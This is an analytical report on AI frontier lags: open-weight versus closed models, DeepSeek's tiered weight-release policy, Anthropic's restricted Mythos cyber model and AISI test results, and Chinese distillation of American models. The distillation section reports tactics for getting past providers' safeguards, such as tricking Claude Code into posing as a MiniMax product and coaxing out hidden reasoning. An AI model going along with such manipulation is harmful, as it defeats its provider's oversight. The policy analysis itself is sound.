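The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's average and the analysis of 17 benchmarks both end in spring 2026, before Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka starts with R1, which was 130 days behind at release. But Meta's Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in July 2024, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days is only a small improvement on the best result before R1.

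But timing can't explain all of the difference between the estimates. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, yaroslavvb estimates a lag of 2.2 months, the smallest in that data, while CAISI estimates eight months. The Intelligence Index relies mainly on tests that developers know well, but CAISI included tests they had not seen.

More recent results on less familiar tests are closer to CAISI's figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a new test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October.

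The gap on well-known general indexes has narrowed since R1 to about three months, but on private tests it widened until at least spring 2026. The lag on unfamiliar tasks still seems to be more than half a year. Cloutier and colleagues saw a similar difference in their own office. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Claude for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Six to eight months is probably the better estimate of how long a leader has a useful ability to itself, unless popular benchmarks test that ability directly.

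### The lag depends on who publishes

All these figures depend on which companies choose to publish their weights. A three-month open-weight lag means that at least one developer could match the best closed models within three months and was willing to publish the weights. If that developer stops publishing, the lag can double even if no developer's ability to build AI has changed.

Meta, the leading publisher of open-weight models in 2024, shows how this can happen. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service.

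Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 8 April 2026. The closed frontier had reached that level on 5 February, so Muse Spark was about two months behind. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that came out twelve days later, was at least five months behind by the same strict rule. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag that spring would have been about three months shorter.

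Some closed developers have also released open-weight models, though usually weaker ones. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8. Two days later, it released GPT-5 as a closed model, which scored 150. gpt-oss-120b was weaker than o1, which OpenAI had been selling since December 2024, and was unlikely to take many customers from GPT-5. Google has similarly published the weights of its small Gemma models. Amazon's Ergo is a more serious contribution, but it was almost six months behind closed models when Amazon published it.

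Chinese companies don't publish everything either. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but sold access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before anyone else could host it.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that would restrict the release of its most capable models. The company still defends open weights in general, arguing that they speed up research and let outsiders inspect a model. But it would approve online services and downloadable weights separately, so approval to sell access to a model would no longer include approval to publish its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

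DeepSeek would test each model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make chemical or biological weapons, manipulate people and escape human control. It would run these tests without the filters that protect its online service, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
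|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model but below the frontier | An analysis of whether the model could cross certain "red lines" |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Proof of an adequate, documented safety margin before those red lines |

DeepSeek would set the level separately for each area of risk, whatever the model's overall ranking. Releases at L2 or above would also need approval from an internal ethics committee (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*).

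Because the levels are relative, DeepSeek's decisions would depend partly on what its competitors release. If Moonshot published a model that was better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model might fall into L1 and need only a routine evaluation for hacking, even if it were more dangerous than any DeepSeek had released before. If everyone else stopped publishing, any DeepSeek model that improved on the existing open-weight models would fall into L2 or L3. The policy would make DeepSeek more cautious about releasing models ahead of other open-weight developers, but would do little to stop it from following them.

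It isn't clear whether the policy is in force. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网.

### If Chinese developers closed their models

Raschka's figures can be used to estimate how a wider Chinese retreat would affect the lag. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, but the best open-weight score would stay at 337 until a developer elsewhere beat it. Until then, the lag would grow by a day every day.

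If American open-weight developers stayed 177 days behind the closed frontier, as Ergo was, they would reach 337 in late February 2027. That lag is about six months, compared with the three-month lag users had with Kimi in early December. The six-month estimate assumes that Amazon releases the weights of its next model, but Amazon could keep that model closed, as Meta did. The lag could then be much longer, because companies such as OpenAI and Google have little reason to release an open-weight model that competes with their best.

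Chinese companies could still sell access to their models, so many customers would notice little difference at first. But a foreign ministry that wanted the newest Chinese model would have to send its documents to a Chinese company, which could refuse to serve it. The open-weight lag would also stop being a rough guide to Chinese developers' ability, since they could be three months behind the American frontier while the best open-weight model was six months behind.

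## How long hacking ability like Claude Mythos's stayed in few hands

DeepSeek's policy covers the release of weights, but a developer can also keep most people from using a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and let only about 50 organisations use, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general sale. Governments and research institutes have tested the model and its rivals closely, so this case gives unusually good evidence of how long a dangerous ability stays only with the company that first had it.

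### What Anthropic announced

To attack software, a hacker usually finds a flaw and then writes an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as copying private files. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better at both steps than earlier models. It announced that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

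Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in free use.

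By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, if they met Anthropic's security requirements. It also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Access has since become easier. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply through a verification programme to use the latest Mythos model at about a third of the original price. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards that block or limit help with hacking.

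### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The result therefore suggests that the model could attack a small, poorly protected firm, but doesn't show whether it could attack a bank.

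Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into the Cyber ECI, a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). If that trend had continued, models would have reached the same level around November.

Most of those benchmarks test exploit writing, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but that could be because they suddenly spent far more on searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

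Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview stood out more for raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. So part of the ability that Anthropic restricted in April was already available elsewhere.

### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI came close to Mythos's hacking ability within about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos, and Willison pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

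This didn't prove that Anthropic had exaggerated, though some people thought it did. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, that no model had completed before.

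By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the most capable did so in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. These figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which tested the American models with their safeguards off. Anthropic was therefore the only company with this ability for just a short time. But customers get the American models with the safeguards on, so unrestricted use stayed with a handful of companies and the organisations they approved.

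Open-weight models took longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If one success is enough, open-weight models matched Mythos Preview's most publicised result in less than four months. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps per attempt, and on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it never got full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

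Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. The table compares the best open-weight result on each test with the results of Mythos and an OpenAI model.

| Test | Claude Mythos | OpenAI | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (complete runs out of 10) | 6 (Preview, newer version) | 3 (GPT-5.5) | 1 (Kimi K3) |
| CyberGym | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 84.5% (GLM-5.3) |
| ExploitBench | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 76.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.4% (GLM-5.3) |
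| Cyber ECI | 165 (Preview) | 162 (GPT-5.5) | 160 (GLM-5.3) |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores come from Z.ai's own testing. GLM-5.3 narrowly won on CyberGym, where a model only has to make a program crash using a known flaw, but the win means little because Epoch AI considers that test practically saturated. GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench, which tests the harder task of turning a flaw into a full exploit, although its score was more than double the 24.4% of GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

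### Two measurements of the lag

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because there were only a few simulations.

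CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The security company Irregular agreed but found GLM-5.2 less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often began long attacks well but never completed one.

A lead of a few months can make a considerable difference to what an attacker can do. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower can, and a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

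Epoch AI measured the lag in October using the Cyber ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking given earlier comes from these scores, some of which are based on only a few tests.

The lag doesn't seem to have grown between July and October. Epoch AI measured it back from October, whereas AISI measured it back from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, four to six months after GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so AISI's method would give nearly the same lag as in July.

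Neither measurement shows that open-weight models have matched Mythos. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models older than Mythos Preview, and it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. On Epoch AI's scale, GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview in October, more than six months after Anthropic's announcement. Closed models gained about 14 points between March and October, or about two a month. If open-weight models improved at the same rate after GLM-5.3, they would have reached Mythos Preview's score in about November, but the best closed models had already reached 171 by October.

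### What a head start is worth

As long as only approved organisations can use a model like Mythos without safeguards, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise use it to find. AISI calls this period "preparation time". How much it helps depends on how quickly people can check, repair and update their software. Anthropic said in June that this work had become the bottleneck, rather than finding flaws.

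If developers can repair 1,000 serious flaws a month, a six-month head start would let them repair 6,000 of the 10,000 that Glasswing partners had found by June. Attackers with a comparable model might find the other 4,000. At 2,000 repairs a month, developers would repair all 10,000 in five months. Speeding up repairs can therefore do as much good as delaying attackers, and it doesn't require any AI company to keep a model secret.

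A software fix protects only the users who install it, and once it is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects. Anthropic estimates, according to SecurityWeek, that a Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's computers, and that they often don't restart to finish installing it until day 11. Many organisations take longer because they test updates first or can't easily shut a system down. Even before models like Mythos, most attacks used known flaws that the victims hadn't yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

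AI makes this delay more dangerous. In September, attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). In a controlled test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

A head start of several months gives developers time to find and fix old flaws. It helps much less with the delay before organisations install each fix, because that delay recurs with every update. Organisations therefore need to install updates faster, whether or not anyone restricts the best models.

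### Black October

On 21 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reports that some of the flaws were more than ten years old and could let an attacker control a web server without a password. OpenAI had found them with AI and spent two months working on repairs with security companies and others. It said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did.

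GitLab fixed another flaw that month, with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). People called this wave of disclosures "Black October", which Scribner (2026) used as a title.

In the PHP case, the head start worked as intended. OpenAI's group could prepare repairs in private, and most British government services stayed online during the rush to install them. But Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for six months by then, and some of the world's most widely used software still had flaws. A selected group looks mainly at the software it is responsible for. GLM-5.3's weights had been due for release almost two months earlier, so an attacker might have found the PHP flaws if OpenAI had looked a little later.

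The wave made Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, less confident. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and saw little sign of unusual harm more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but is "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive and turbulent period ahead. Lambert adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

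GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 was worse than Mythos at writing exploits, and by the time it came out, defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos's help. In April, attackers would have had far more unrepaired flaws to exploit. Black October also doesn't show that open-weight models caused a disaster, since defenders found the best-known flaws.

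### Who gets protection first

The best argument for restricting access is that Anthropic can widen it later but could never take back published weights. Attackers can also adapt faster than many victims. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

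A small group of defenders can also protect many people who never use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these partners fixes its software, everyone who installs the update benefits.

But a company that decides who gets help first has a lot of power, even if it chooses well. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. By then it had approved about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand in need. A hospital that wrote its own patient database couldn't count on Apple or Microsoft to check it.

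Safeguards on public models can shut out defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered a break-in involving OpenAI's models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its investigation because safeguards stopped American models from helping. Z.ai, which develops GLM, uses this argument for publishing weights, saying that an open world needs "an open shield". Yet it too gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks.

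The same ability can also be used to attack. A partner that can find flaws in its own products can look for them in a competitor's products or a foreign ministry's network. Anthropic keeps records of use for 30 days by default to check for misuse, but outsiders have to trust it to enforce its rules fairly, including against large customers and its own government.

The US government can also overrule Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign electricity company that relied on Mythos 5 for its defence could do nothing about either decision.

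Restricting access may also do little to stop the most capable attackers. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may have very good models that it hasn't made public. If so, keeping Mythos from the public mainly stops criminals and weaker states, because the strongest states can develop their own models.

On balance, Anthropic's decision in April looks right, because nobody knew how much damage an open release would do and a slower release left other options open. The case for keeping access so narrow weakened every month. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, attackers can use that level of ability freely, and continuing to restrict Mythos Preview would only keep defenders from using it. By then, the leading companies have a stronger model and face the same decision again. If the lag stays at about half a year, a few companies and their governments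 could always be deciding who gets the newest hacking ability first.

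## How Chinese developers keep up with far less compute

China depends less on American decisions about access than a hospital or a small state does, because its own developers build models that come close to the American ones. They do this with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet Chinese models lag American ones by only seven months on average, and since 2023 the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, by Epoch AI's measure.

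### What a tenfold gap predicts

The formula from the first section predicts that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will lag by less than a year, because compute and algorithms both improve so fast. If both sides' compute grows fivefold each year, the lag is 10 months when algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and 7 months when they become 10 times as efficient. The measured average lag of seven months is within that range, so the Chinese record may need no special explanation.

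Running the formula backwards gives the compute gap that a lag implies. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a seven-month lag implies a gap of about 5, because 15 to the power of 7/12 is 4.9. If the real gap is 10, Chinese developers must then be getting about twice as much from their compute as American ones do. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same lag implies a gap of 9.8, and there is no extra efficiency to explain. While estimates of algorithmic progress differ this much, the comparison can't show whether Chinese developers have a twofold efficiency advantage.

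The size of the compute gap is uncertain too. The two countries' shares of compute differ by a factor of seven, but the gap between individual companies can be larger. If MiniMax and Zhipu had equal budgets, each had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's, and the formula gives a lag of 9 to 13 months. Alibaba and ByteDance are much bigger and may be closer to the American companies. These budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, whereas the formula considers only the compute that goes into a single model.

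The measured lag is imprecise because a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models only every few weeks or months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. Comparing a Chinese model with a slightly weaker American one overstates the lag, and comparing it with a slightly stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines.

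### Inventing methods and copying them

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could make up for it: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, and using their models. Each helps the developer catch up only if rivals with more compute benefit less. For example, a method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

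Developers with less compute plausibly invent more. DeepSeek had to save compute, and it developed GRPO, the training method behind R1, and MLA, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while running. A company with small training runs can also try untested ideas more easily, because a failure on the world's largest run would be very expensive.

But finding out whether an idea works takes compute. A company with ten times as much can test more ideas, and at larger scale. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, also improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Rich companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts the salary of an early-career researcher at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salary is about twice as high. Modern language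 models, the research on how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concludes that richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing new methods.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it, and rivals approached AlphaFold 2 and o1 within months. But a follower still has to train a new model after it learns the method, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy finished training recipes. Leaders can also copy followers. When DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI can use it the next day, and researchers move between poor and rich laboratories in both directions.

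Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps poorer developers much more than richer ones. This seems slightly too pessimistic about the followers, because a company can only copy what it doesn't already have. If the richest labs make most of the important discoveries, the poorer ones have more to gain from copying. That advantage has probably shrunk as American companies have become more secretive. Copying a method also doesn't give a follower the compute to use it on the same scale.

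### How distillation works

The remaining way to keep up is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model on examples from a rival's stronger "teacher" model.

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at physics. It collects thousands of physics problems and asks the teacher for worked solutions. It then throws out the wrong and badly written ones, using a program that checks the answers or another model that grades them. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce each remaining solution, one token at a time.

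In the original version of the method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

loss = −Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) · ln *p*ₛ(*x*)

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *p*ₛ(*x*) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives "doctor" 70% and "nurse" 20%, the student learns from one example that both words are plausible. A rival that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text. It has to treat the word the teacher chose as the single right answer, and the loss becomes −ln *p*ₛ for that word. If the student gave the word a 25% chance, its loss is 1.39, and if training raises the chance to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. This is the same as ordinary training on text, except that a stronger model wrote the text. Epoch AI notes that calling it distillation is strictly inaccurate, but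 nearly everyone does.

Distillation saves compute because the teacher model's developer has already done the search for good solutions. Many of R1's attempts at problems failed during its reinforcement learning, but a student model trained on R1's finished solutions is trained only on answers worth imitating. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) made a similar point, that a developer pays for an expensive query once and can use the answer for training repeatedly.

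The article is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, which contain several examples of researchers using OpenAI's models to produce training material. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and making 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, and then refined and scored it. In a 2026 project, the university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents, to teach a smaller model to do the same.

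### How much a student can learn

DeepSeek tried large-scale distillation with its own model, R1. It trained several smaller Qwen models on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, with these results.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
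| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The second column understates R1's size, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. R1's 32-billion-parameter student is far smaller, but it came within ten percentage points of R1 on all three tests.

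Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. This difference suggests that the savings depend more on the test than on any general gain in ability. The smallest distilled model scored about as high as the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, but nobody would choose it over GPT-4 for general work.

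Epoch AI has two rougher comparisons for broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as much training data. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only 56% of direct comparisons. But the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer with little compute do several times as much with it, though probably not ten times.

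Distillation doesn't take much data. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, or about 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model in the later stages of training. Even at Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $500,000 and 100 billion would cost $12.5 million. The smaller sum is about 9% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, and most models cost far less to query than Mythos Preview.

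Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 44 points lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distillation can also produce models that do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and poorly elsewhere, which would help explain why Chinese models look better on public tests than on private ones.

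A student model also cannot learn everything by imitation. An agent needs practice recovering from its own mistakes, and the teacher's examples show mainly the teacher's mistakes, if any. Lambert argues that reasoning in many different settings requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Chinese developers therefore still have to build practice environments and use their own compute for trial and error.

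### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper about competition with China, says Chinese laboratories opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, and calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage".

The US government made broader accusations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says that distillation is the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it.

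According to the agencies, Chinese developers got around restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams, switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and tried to get models to reveal their hidden reasoning. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

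The part about DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer still. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. Most of the listed models can't have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time.

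Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation in the models' writing. One method arranges models in a family tree based on the words and phrases each one overuses. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give them, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

Distillation is common and isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor. American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing concrete. In official documents, the Chinese government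 encourages companies to distil models to make AI cheap enough for factories, but doesn't tell them to use American ones.

### How much distillation explains

The same official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

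Epoch AI's estimate supports something in between. If distillation makes compute go three times as far, a tenfold compute gap becomes an effective gap of 3.3. The formula then gives a lag of four to five months instead of seven to ten. So distillation could shorten the lag by three to five months, which is a lot when the whole lag is about seven. But even without it, Chinese developers would be only about a year behind, because they have good engineers, published research and fast-growing budgets.

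Distillation also can't make a model better than its teacher at the abilities it copies. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. This makes distillation less valuable to a state that wants to dominate others, though a state that only wants to stop its rival from dominating may find a copy that arrives five months later good enough.

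### How American chips reach China

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. The lead shrank anyway, partly because Chinese developers kept getting American chips.

Some Chinese developers bought chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors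 have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. US law restricts the sale of chips but, as Epoch AI notes, generally permits remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate. China's 10% share of compute therefore understates the compute its developers can use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

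Smuggling alone affects the lag less than its scale suggests. If it supplied a third of China's compute, China would have had two thirds as much without it, and the compute gap would be 1.5 times as large. By the formula, this would add only one to two months to the lag. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* likewise concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American companies.

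Legal sales could supply that many. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States lets China buy three million H200s, a newer Nvidia chip with about the same raw computing speed as the H100, in 2026. This would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. It would also more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, which by the formula would shorten the lag by three to four months. A single change in American export policy could therefore matter more than years of smuggling. In the latest change, on 16 November 2026, Washington announced further limits.

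### Chips made in China

China cannot yet make enough good chips to do without American ones. Its main hope is Huawei, which will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

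The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that feed data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. China makes little of it, and Huawei will use up its stock of foreign memory this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as China can make in 2028 would raise that share to only 11%.

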